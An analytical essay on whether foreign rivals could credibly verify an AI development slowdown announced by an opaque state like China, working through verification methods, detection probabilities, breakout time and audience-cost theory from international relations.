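# Could Rivals Believe an AI Slowdown Announced by an Opaque State?

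## What an announced AI slowdown is and why outsiders might doubt it

An announced AI slowdown is a government's public declaration that it has slowed or stopped the development of the most capable AI systems in its country. Suppose a government that censors its press and controls its courts declares that its companies have stopped training AI models above a certain size. A foreign rival then has to decide whether to slow down too. Doing so would give both countries time to make a dangerous technology safer if the declaration is true, but the rival would give away whatever lead it had if the declaration is false.

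As of early December 2026, no state has declared a halt of this kind. VOA reports that the American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough from their November summit. Senior Chinese figures have rejected the idea of slowing down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

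The closest real example of an announced slowdown comes from a company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

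### The terms

An opaque state is one whose conduct outsiders cannot check through a free press, independent courts, an elected opposition or open access. China is the main case because it is the opaque state most advanced in AI development, but the reasoning would apply to any other opaque state. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

Developers build such systems in stages, and every stage uses compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI systems. A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model does well on its training data. The first run, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then improves particular skills, such as coding or operating a computer, with more specialised data and practice tasks. Inference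 is using a trained model to answer questions or carry out work.

A follower can also recover part of a leader's progress at much lower cost through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A state could therefore sincerely stop its own largest training runs and still improve by copying from a rival that has not stopped.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification in this sense does not require certainty. How much confidence is enough depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a state needs, once it starts cheating, to gain an advantage that its rival cannot undo.

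Nobody has a good figure for breakout time in AI, but the size of the American lead gives a rough starting point. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead were six months and American companies stopped while a Chinese project kept up its pace, a check that took five months to expose the cheating would leave one month to respond before the project caught up. Breaking out takes more than catching up, though, and a follower that relies on distillation runs short of things to copy once the leader stops. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi says he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers would push the frontier far on their own.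 If he is right, a rival has more time to catch cheating than the six-month figure suggests.

### Three kinds of restraint and the traces they leave

A government that announces a slowdown could mean a limit on large training runs, a limit on AI that does AI research, or a delay in releasing finished models. Each would leave very different evidence for outsiders to find.

The limit on training runs is the easiest to write down. Two bills before the US Congress would impose one. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would freeze work on systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a round figure), a thousand chips would reach that threshold in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four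 months. Ten thousand would reach it in about twelve days, so the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular size of building.

Large training runs leave physical traces because the chips must be bought, housed and powered. The operators' logs record which jobs ran and for how long, but an outsider without access to them learns mainly that the capacity exists. A violator can also make the physical traces smaller. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They expect big runs to happen in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but they expect violators to spread the work out under a prohibition.

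Limits on the size of pre-training runs may also cover a shrinking share of AI development. Scher and Thiergart chose a cap on pre-training as their example because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk, and they allowed that agreements might later have to cover post-training or inference. That time may have come sooner than they expected. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. The estimate is partly a projection and describes two American companies, so it can't be applied directly to China. But if Chinese developers are shifting their compute in the same way, their government could fully keep a promise to limit pre-training and give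 up very little.

The limit on AI that does AI research is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Many safety researchers worry about this most. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to work on the next one, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, lists other forms the limit could take: caps on how long AI agents may work unattended, monitoring of how much compute a company uses to run models internally, and a ban on AI starting training runs by itself. A Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would restrict both dangerous AI research and the scale of training, under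 a coalition led by the United States and China.

Inside a company, this sort of work shows up in job logs, code repositories and records of who used which chips, but almost none of it is visible from outside. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, contrasts the problem with Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Limits on this work would be the least visible kind of restraint, but they are also the closest to what Gao Wen seems willing to consider. He said that any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and should leave AI progress as a whole alone.

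Anyone can see that a release is delayed, but the delay is weak evidence of restraint. The developer can still finish the model, use it internally, let it help build the next one, or pass it to the armed forces, and the public would see no difference. A delay also deprives outsiders of evidence they now have. The evaluations that consistently put Chinese models behind American ones depend on having models to test. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, foreign estimates of Chinese capability would become less accurate just when a rival most needed them.

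So the kind of restraint that is easiest for outsiders to observe constrains the announcing state least. Governments have faced this problem before with nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where, as the New Indian Express column points out, other states could not detect them from a distance.

An announced slowdown is harder for outsiders to check than an announced stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models and adds that progress "will still seem fast". METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in the autumn that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer in that position could cut its pace by a third and still be improving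 its models faster than the year before. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, which it was invited to conduct, and a foreign government would not have that access in an opaque state.

### What a rival has to believe

Behind the single sentence "we have stopped" there are five separate claims, and a rival needs good reason to accept all of them before it can safely act on the announcement:

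1. The government has really ordered a halt.
2. The halt covers the activity that matters.
3. The companies and laboratories are obeying it.
4. No hidden project continues.
5. The halt will last.

It will often be easy to confirm that an order exists, but a speech is not an order, and a policy document may express only a wish. Qian complains that Americans regularly mistake the ambitions stated in Chinese central policy documents for achievements, and so overrate Chinese AI. The same habit could lead them to underrate it if they took a document about restraint as proof that someone had switched something off. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, so there is no settled legal form that foreign readers would expect a halt to take.

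An honest announcement can still mislead if it covers too little. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Both could keep that pledge while training larger models every month, because it covers the use of AI, not its development. Vague terms are another problem. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned "artificial general intelligence" the same month, and the member who wrote the ordinance told Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city can't currently enforce it because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. If a national government announced a halt to "dangerous" AI, its rivals would face much the same difficulty and couldn't show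 that it had broken its word.

Companies may not obey an order to slow down, even when the government is sincere. They have commercial reasons to keep going, and may not know that they are in breach. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the Hong Kong session at which Gao spoke, cautioned that the firms building leading models may be unable to tell in advance when a model will cross the limits set on it. This matters a great deal for a limit on what AI may do in research, but hardly at all for a size limit, because a developer can count operations before it starts.

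The absence of a hidden project is the hardest claim to support, because even full openness at declared sites does not show what is happening at undeclared ones. The AI Frontiers commentary is optimistic. It argues that chip production is so concentrated that an audit of the main suppliers would let the United States and China count the chips in existence and compare the total with the chips at known projects. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which they think may be hard to find. The method is sound, but it needs records from chipmakers, and where an opaque state makes some of its own chips, the records for those chips come from the government whose word is in question.

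A halt is easy to reverse because stopping a training run destroys nothing. The chips, staff and data remain in place, and work can resume as soon as someone gives the instruction. Anthropic's delay runs from November to January, and the company will extend it if it is unhappy with its progress on safety by then, but outsiders cannot yet know whether that will happen. A rival has to judge how quickly it would notice a restart and whether enough of the breakout time would remain to respond.

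The declaration holds only if all of these claims are true. A rival that gave each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it were true, would give the whole declaration about a one-in-three chance.

### Doubt in both directions, and the puzzle of central control

Some foreign doubt is not a response to evidence. Qian argues that American fear of losing a race persists despite data showing Chinese models months behind, because people suspect that the benchmarks miss something or that China has a secret advantage. A rival who thinks this way would discount almost any announcement.

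Beijing also has doubts, and some of them are reasonable. In the same essay, Amodei asks American companies to slow down and says he wants to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", partly by tightening controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could easily see this as an offer to freeze the race with China behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. American restraint is also not easy to check. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, but Zvi thinks the evaluators are getting less than that, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

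The opaque state differs in its central control over its own companies, which ought to make a halt easier to carry out. In the United States, the current administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, and Amodei's plan needs an antitrust waiver before rival firms may agree on a slower pace. A government in Beijing's position can presumably just order its companies to slow down. It would also have fewer people to instruct. Qian notes that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

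Tight state control of AI laboratories also makes a secret exemption easier. A government that can order every laboratory to stop can also exempt one or let one restart later, and a small staff leaves fewer people who might reveal it. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies publicly urged Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development. An American programme that broke a public promise would have to keep people like that quiet. A rival therefore can't treat the announcing government's control over its industry as a reason to believe or doubt the announcement until it knows something about how the government is using that control.

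## How much evidence a rival needs before it believes

A rival learns almost nothing from the announcement itself. A government that has secretly carried on will say the same thing as one that has really stopped, because both want the rival to stop. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that a dishonest speaker can make it as easily as an honest one.

A state that is behind in the AI race is the most tempted to bluff. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China proposed by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. One reason it gives for China to accept is that China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But China would benefit even more from a pause that only the United States kept.

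An announcement is some evidence of a halt if a cheating government would be less willing to make it than an honest one, perhaps for fear of exposure. Suppose a rival is 40% confident that a government is honest, and thinks an honest government would announce a halt 90% of the time and a cheating one 60% of the time. Hearing the announcement should raise its confidence to 50%. Some statements should raise confidence by less. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the November pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. The public knows of it because the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned it in a television interview.

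Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, found that a cooperative move reveals little about a player's motives when little is at stake. They had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round game in pairs. A lottery made each player either benign (best off if both cooperated) or hostile (best off cheating a partner who cooperated), and players knew the odds but not their partner's type. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, in a pool where roughly half the players were benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, they made nearly 85%.

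### When a search finds nothing

To get better evidence, a rival has to look for cheating, and if the halt is real, it will mostly find nothing. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the halt being real before it looks, and d the probability that it would detect cheating if there were any. Nobody has measured p or d for AI, so the values below are illustrative.

Imagine 100 announcements, of which 40 are true (p = 0.4). If d is 0.5, the rival catches 30 of the 60 cheats and misses 30. That leaves 70 announcements with no sign of cheating, and 40 of them are true, so the rival's belief should rise to 0.57. If d is 0.9, it misses only six cheats, and its belief should rise to 40 out of 46, or 0.87. In general, belief after a search that finds nothing is:

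p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The value of d depends on the kind of restraint promised as well as on the rival's effort. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that a state's own satellites and other remote instruments can pick up large AI facilities and odd patterns in energy use, chip imports and payments, but have limited power against software violations or determined concealment. So the same satellites might give a d of 0.8 for a promise to build no new data centres and 0.05 for a promise to stop AI from doing AI research. Finding nothing would then raise a rival's belief from 0.4 to 0.77 in the first case and to 0.41 in the second.

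### How sure is sure enough

How confident a rival must be that a halt is real before matching it depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let G be what it gains by matching a real halt, compared with carrying on alone, and L what it loses by matching a false one. If it believes the halt is real with probability b, matching gains it bG − (1 − b)L on average, which is positive only when b is greater than L/(L + G). If it would lose four times as much from matching a false halt as it would gain from matching a real one (L = 4, G = 1), b must be greater than 0.8.

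The required detection chance, d, is easier to work out in odds. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the halt is real by 1/(1 − d), and the rival should match once those odds exceed L/G. If L/G is 4, a rival with a belief of 0.4 starts at odds of 2 to 3, which must grow more than sixfold, so d must be above 0.83. A belief of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, which must grow more than 36-fold, so d must be above 0.97. The table shows how high d must be when G is 1.

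| Belief before looking (p) | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | no search needed | no search needed | no search needed |

The history of arms control seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when states grow unsure about each other. States confident of an adversary's restraint can manage informally, without monitoring, while states that expect an adversary to cheat in secret sign nothing. If political upheaval on the other side, for example, weakens that expectation of cheating, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. In the table, a rival that moves from 0.1 to 0.5 no longer needs near-perfect detection, only a level that a good inspection system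 might provide.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) derives a bar of the same form from a model of the security dilemma, in which two states that would both prefer restraint end up in conflict because each fears that the other won't hold back. This version shows more clearly that G is the value of mutual restraint minus the payoff the rival could have got by pushing ahead while the other side stood still. The larger that payoff, the smaller G is and the higher the bar. If it exceeds the value of mutual restraint, G is negative and no amount of evidence will make matching worthwhile.

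In the same model, the two states must trust each other to avoid a race. If one state mistrusts the other too much, both end up racing, even when everyone knows that the mistrustful state means well, because the other state expects it to race and so races too. If Beijing halted but thought Washington would never do the same, it would have little reason to stay halted, and Washington would be right to doubt that the halt would last.

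I suspect that much of the disagreement over matching a Chinese halt is really about L and G.

Vaynman points out that a state which wrongly expects restraint, and so fails to match a threat, can lose more than it would have spent on arming. That is a reason to set L high. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race is likely to end in disaster for both countries will set G high too. If G and L are both 4, the bar drops to 0.5, and at p = 0.4 a d of just over a third is enough. Two officials who agree about every satellite photograph could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they set G and L differently.

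### Adding up weak sources

Few single sources are likely to have a d of 0.83, but several weaker ones can reach it together. If three independent sources would each catch cheating half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight, so their combined d is 0.875. Two such sources have a combined d of 0.75. If the rival's belief starts at 0.4, two reports of no cheating raise it to 0.73 and three raise it to 0.84, so the rival needs all three to pass a threshold of 0.8.

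Combining sources of evidence works best when each can detect what the others miss. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's chain of custody could still help detect training spread over many small sites, which is hard to catch through inspections. A rival with a good inspection team would therefore gain more from one well-placed informant than from a second team of inspectors.

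Sources that one government controls are not independent. Suppose the three clean reports are a power company's meter readings, customs records of chip imports and an AI developer's own logs. In an opaque state, the same government can pressure all three sources, and if it falsifies one report, the rival should expect it to have falsified the others. The combined d therefore stays at 0.5 and belief stops at 0.57, even if the state releases ten more official documents.

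Foreign sources can also fail together without anyone arranging it. Satellites and the sales records of foreign chipmakers might both miss a project that ran on domestic chips in an old factory. If a quarter of the ways to cheat would escape every source a rival has, its d can never exceed 0.75, and a belief that starts at 0.4 can never exceed 0.73, however many sources the rival adds.

### Detection takes time

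If a rival has a 20% chance of noticing cheating in any given month, its chance of having noticed is 74% after six months and 87% after nine. A rival that starts out 40% confident that the slowdown is real needs that chance to exceed 83%, so it would have to watch for nine months before matching the slowdown. A rival that starts out 10% confident would have to watch for 17.

Those months have to be set against breakout time. If that is six months, about a quarter of cheats will break out unnoticed.

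Watching after the decision also matters, because a rival that catches cheating early loses less. Suppose early discovery cuts the loss from 4 to 1. With a six-month breakout time and the same 20% monthly chance of detection, the average loss from matching a false halt is about 1.8, and the bar for matching falls from 0.8 to 0.64. So a rival that can keep watching and quickly restart its own programme can match a halt on weaker evidence.

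The AI Futures Project thinks breakout could take far longer than six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Over ten years, a 2% monthly chance of detection adds up to a 91% chance of being caught. But the estimate comes from the people who designed the plan, and it assumes joint audits of chip factories and data centres, which a bare announcement doesn't provide.

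Simple compounding also overstates the chance of detection, because it treats every cheat as equally easy to catch. Suppose half of all cheats face a 40% monthly chance of discovery and the other half have hidden their work perfectly. The chance of detection in the first month is still 20%, but after six months it is 48%, not the 74% that simple compounding gives, and it never passes 50%. Once the careless cheats have been caught, another month without a detection adds very little evidence of compliance.

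A clean record may not predict future behavior either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI, and describes two problems that apply equally to China. A state's intentions can change, because new leaders take over or current ones change their minds. And a state that would exploit a large advantage may behave well until it has one.

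### False alarms

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a real halt never sets off an alarm. Let f be the chance that it does. Belief after an alarm is then pf / (pf + (1 − p)d). With p at 0.4, d at 0.5 and f at 0.1, an alarm should cut belief to 0.12. If f is 0.4, the same alarm should cut it only to 0.35, because honest governments are then nearly as likely as cheats to set one off.

Adding sources makes false alarms more common. If each of three independent sources has a 10% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. A rival that treated any single alarm as proof would give up on more than a quarter of real halts.

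Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that states misread each other more often when actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations, and when the media are less free. Both conditions would hold for an AI halt in an opaque state. They also find that two well-meaning states eventually learn to trust each other if both can see when one has misread the other. If only the observer knows what it saw, a single misreading can lead to lasting conflict, because the state it misread can't tell whether the observer is retaliating for something that never happened or is simply hostile.

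That is a reason to tell the accused state what the alarm was, though doing so may expose the source. The planned American-Chinese channel for AI incidents might carry such a message. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he did not mention using the channel for questions about compliance.

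### Wanting to disbelieve, and wanting to believe

Random errors tend to even out over time, but governments also make errors that lean in one direction. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1976 book on misperception shaped the field, traced many of them to psychology and systematic mistakes in judgement. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found one such bias in a survey experiment. A representative sample of Americans took other states' aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted friendly ones. An observer with this bias might treat a search with a d of 0.9 as if its d were 0.5, and so reach a belief of only 0.57 instead of 0.87. An observer whose belief starts at zero will stay there whatever the search finds.

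Qian describes something similar in Washington, where people told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could be comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big. Without a stated threshold, no evidence can show that it has been met. Chinese commentators can be just as hard to satisfy. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think Americans calling for a slowdown and Americans opposing one share the aim of containing China. Anyone who sees both positions as hostile could not take an American slowdown as evidence of anything but hostility.

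Kydd, a political scientist, defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This belief about motives affects p but is not the same as p, because a hostile state might really halt if it was short of chips. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. In later work, he argued that they could do so however little they trusted each other at first.

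Yoder and Haynes's players did much worse than that. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs in which both players were benign failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where Kydd's theory gives cooperation its best chance. Students playing strangers for a dollar or less are very different from governments, but the result suggests that low initial trust reduces cooperation more than the theory predicts.

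A leader under public pressure to slow AI, or in need of a successful summit, may also want to believe the announcement and so overrate the search. Such a government might treat a d of 0.5 as 0.9 and match the slowdown when the evidence supports a belief of only 0.57. If L is 4 and G is 1, it loses 1.14 on average, while a government that makes the opposite mistake, refusing to match when the evidence supports a belief of 0.87, forgoes 0.35. If L and G are both 1, matching at 0.57 still comes out slightly ahead on average, and refusing at 0.87 forgoes 0.74. Which bias is more dangerous therefore depends on L and G, and a government would do well to settle its estimates of L, G and d before it learns what the search has found.

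## What a state without a free press or independent courts cannot use as proof

In the earlier example, announcing a halt raised a rival's confidence only from 40% to 50%, because 60% of cheating governments would make the same announcement. If fear of a scandal at home cut that share to 10%, the announcement would raise the rival's confidence to 86%. A rival that needed 80% could then match the halt without any search. Democracies may get some of this effect from their domestic institutions, but an opaque state has only weak substitutes for them.

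### What each institution does for a promise

A free press mainly helps by revealing breaches. *The Watchful Eye* (Slantchev, 2004) models a leader, an opposition that wants office, and citizens trying to work out whether the leader's policies are good. In the model, citizens in both democracies and autocracies rarely learn enough from politicians to punish a bad leader. An opposition that fears repression, for instance, backs whatever the government does. Independent news can fix part of the problem even if it is sometimes wrong or biased, so long as the government can't easily manipulate it. A censored newspaper would print nothing about a secret training run whether or not one existed, so a rival can learn nothing from its silence.

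Someone also has to act on what the press reports. Potter and Baum analysed military disputes over 35 years and found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only where the media reach widely and the opposition is robust. An opposition party can keep asking about a secret data centre after reporters have moved on, and it may win votes if the answer embarrasses the government. China's closest equivalent is rivalry inside the Communist Party, which outsiders rarely see.

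A legislature can question officials and refuse them money, but its main value to a rival may be that it slows reversal. If Congress passed the House bill freezing large training runs, a president could not lawfully lift the freeze early without another vote. China's National People's Congress has never voted down a bill put before it, so a Chinese statute would do little to slow a leader who changed his mind. A published law would still be more useful than a speech, because companies and local officials would have to know what it required and foreigners could compare the text with what they saw.

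Courts can punish a company that breaks a law limiting AI development and protect the employee who exposes it, but no country's courts can do much to enforce a promise made only in a speech. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be unlikely to rule against a project that its leaders had approved.

Weak courts and regulators can also keep a country's leaders from learning about violations. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials who depend on an AI company for investment and prestige might help it evade a halt in the same way, even if the national leader's promise were sincere.

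Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, and in many countries shareholders can sue if the accounts mislead them. Alibaba and Tencent publish audited accounts for investors in Hong Kong. A sharp fall in their spending on data centres would be some evidence of a slowdown, but the accounts don't show what their existing chips are computing. DeepSeek is privately owned and publishes no accounts.

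### Whistleblowers, leaks and emigrants

A whistleblower can reveal things that financial accounts and satellite images can't, such as whether a company has let its AI resume work on its successor. Even in open countries, exposure may take years. The US National Security Agency had been collecting data from American internet companies through its PRISM programme for about six years when a contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed it in 2013. He then faced criminal charges. If a president moved AI research into a classified programme, anyone who exposed it would also risk prosecution.

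A Chinese whistleblower would have no newspaper at home willing to print the story and no independent judge to appeal to. Leaks still happen, as in November 2019, when *The New York Times* published more than 400 pages of internal Chinese documents about the mass detentions in Xinjiang, which had expanded sharply in 2017. But that policy involved a huge number of officials who could have leaked it, while a hidden AI project might need only a few hundred people. If breakout time were six months, a leak after two years would come too late.

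Emigrants can speak more freely, but they only know what was happening when they left, and some have motives of their own. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz. Around the same time, American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had invented the story. A rival should therefore give most weight to claims it can check, such as the address of a building.

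Foreign business partners face less danger but can observe less. An engineer who services machines in a Chinese chip factory may know how busy the factory is without knowing who gets the chips. Published lists have a similar limit. China's internet regulator lists the generative AI services it has registered for public use, so a gap in the list would be evidence of delayed releases but not of slower training.

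An opaque state could make these sources more informative by leaving its AI researchers free to travel, publish and work abroad. If it confined them to the country just after announcing a halt, a rival would lose one of its few ways to learn of cheating, though the government might only want to stop foreign companies from hiring them.

### Audience costs, premise by premise

The best-known argument that democracies make more believable commitments comes from Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, the political damage from retreating in public, which grow as the confrontation goes on. Escalating in public is therefore evidence of resolve, because a bluffer would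 be risking that damage. Researchers call this "tying hands", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it as one of four kinds of costly signal. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage in sending this signal because voters can remove a leader fairly easily.

For the theory to work for a promise to stop developing AI, five things would have to be true:

- The promise is clear enough for people to recognise a breach.
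- Someone at home finds out about the breach.
- They object to the broken promise itself, even if they like the new policy.
- They can punish the leader.
- The foreign rival knows all of this.

Fearon's theory is about threats. If a leader threatens war and then backs down, everyone can see that there was no war. But a state can break a promise of restraint by secretly restarting AI training, without any such public event.

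Suppose a leader would gain 10 from cheating and lose 20 if exposed. The leader will keep the promise only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the chance is 5%, the loss would have to exceed 200 to deter cheating. An opaque state can therefore get almost no credibility even from an audience that would be furious about cheating.

There is also much less research on promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro wrote in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of assurances had "only recently begun to receive the attention it deserves". Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment, from which Takei (2025) concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But such surveys tell people that a leader has broken a promise, while a government that cheats in secret tries to keep people from finding out.

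### Can an autocrat have an audience?

Colleagues can remove even an autocrat if they can plot without being caught and if their own careers would survive the change. Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts. Stalin's colleagues could not have done the same to him because he controlled the secret police himself.

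Some statistical evidence supports the distinction. In disputes between 1946 and 1999, the estimated chance that a state would answer a military challenge with military action was about 27% if the challenger was a democracy or a single-party regime, and 48% if it was a personal dictatorship. Other states apparently took single-party regimes about as seriously as democracies.

It isn't clear which group China belongs in now. It is a single-party state, but it abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi has removed a series of senior generals and named no successor. Foreigners can't easily tell whether his colleagues could still punish him. Even if they could, they would be unlikely to punish him for a secret restart. Senior officials would probably know about it without the press, but many of them would have approved it.

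Ordinary citizens can also put pressure on an autocrat. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that a government reveals its intentions when it allows or stifles anti-foreign protests, because protests are risky for the government and repressing them hurts it politically. Allowing them shows resolve, since the crowd may turn on a leader who compromises. Stopping them is reassuring because it shows that the government is willing to accept political harm at home to cooperate abroad, according to ChinaFile's summary of her book *Powerful Patriots*.

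China's record on nationalist protests suggests that its government chooses which ones to allow. It allowed anti-American demonstrations in 1999 but repressed them in 2001, and it tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996, according to the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR 2014).

Beijing has had no comparable protests to suppress over AI, because crowds have not taken to the streets for larger training runs. By Weiss's argument, it would be mildly reassuring if Beijing silenced nationalist commentators who attacked a slowdown as surrender. But that would only be evidence that the leadership wanted good relations with its rival at the time, which a government that was cheating would also want.

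### The sceptics' tests

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. They took the 54 crises involving the United States from a standard catalogue of crises since 1945, coded them by how clear the threat was, and studied in detail the cases most favorable to the theory. They found hardly any evidence for it. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency.

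The clearest case was the Suez Crisis. In October 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt an ultimatum over the canal, attacked when Egypt refused, and stopped within days under American financial pressure. If audience costs were large, Prime Minister Anthony Eden should have suffered serious political damage for retreating. But in September, 49% of British respondents had opposed an ultimatum and 34% had supported one. Just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of the crisis. He resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

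Snyder and Borghard found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When voters did turn on a leader, as they did with Jimmy Carter over the American hostages in Iran, they had wanted tougher action before he made his threats. According to an adviser to Egypt's President Nasser, film of an anti-war rally in London persuaded Nasser to drop his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Openness made the British threat less believable because it let Nasser see how divided Britain was.

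These are a handful of cases picked by two researchers. Audience costs might also matter mainly because they stop leaders from making empty threats, which would leave no crisis to study. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that we can observe what happens to those leaders.

*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) found that the datasets researchers most often used to show a democratic advantage contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many entries were military incidents in which nobody had demanded anything. In a dataset built to record real coercive threats, democracies did no better than other states. This also weakens the evidence in favour of single-party regimes, because the 27% and 48% figures come from the same sort of data.

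### Who would punish a secret restart?

If a US president promised China a halt to AI training and then secretly resumed it, voters who feared losing the AI race might well approve. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. The Suez result supports their doubt.

The president would also have an excuse for backing down. Snyder and Borghard cite survey experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically if the president could point to new information that justified the reversal. A president could claim that China had cheated first, and voters could not easily check it.

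If a US president broke a promise to slow AI development, the voters most likely to object would be those who wanted the slowdown for their own safety. They would be angry about the danger, and the broken promise would mostly be a reason to distrust the president in future. A US promise is therefore more believable if many Americans want a slowdown regardless of what China does, and China can find out whether they do by following the open debate in the US.

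Some Chinese citizens and officials presumably also fear dangerous AI, but those who do are harder for foreigners to count and have fewer ways to remove a leader who ignores them. Foreign governments could punish either country with sanctions or by refusing later deals. Patell and Guest point out that this threat would fade if cheating gave a country such a large advantage that it no longer needed other states' goodwill.

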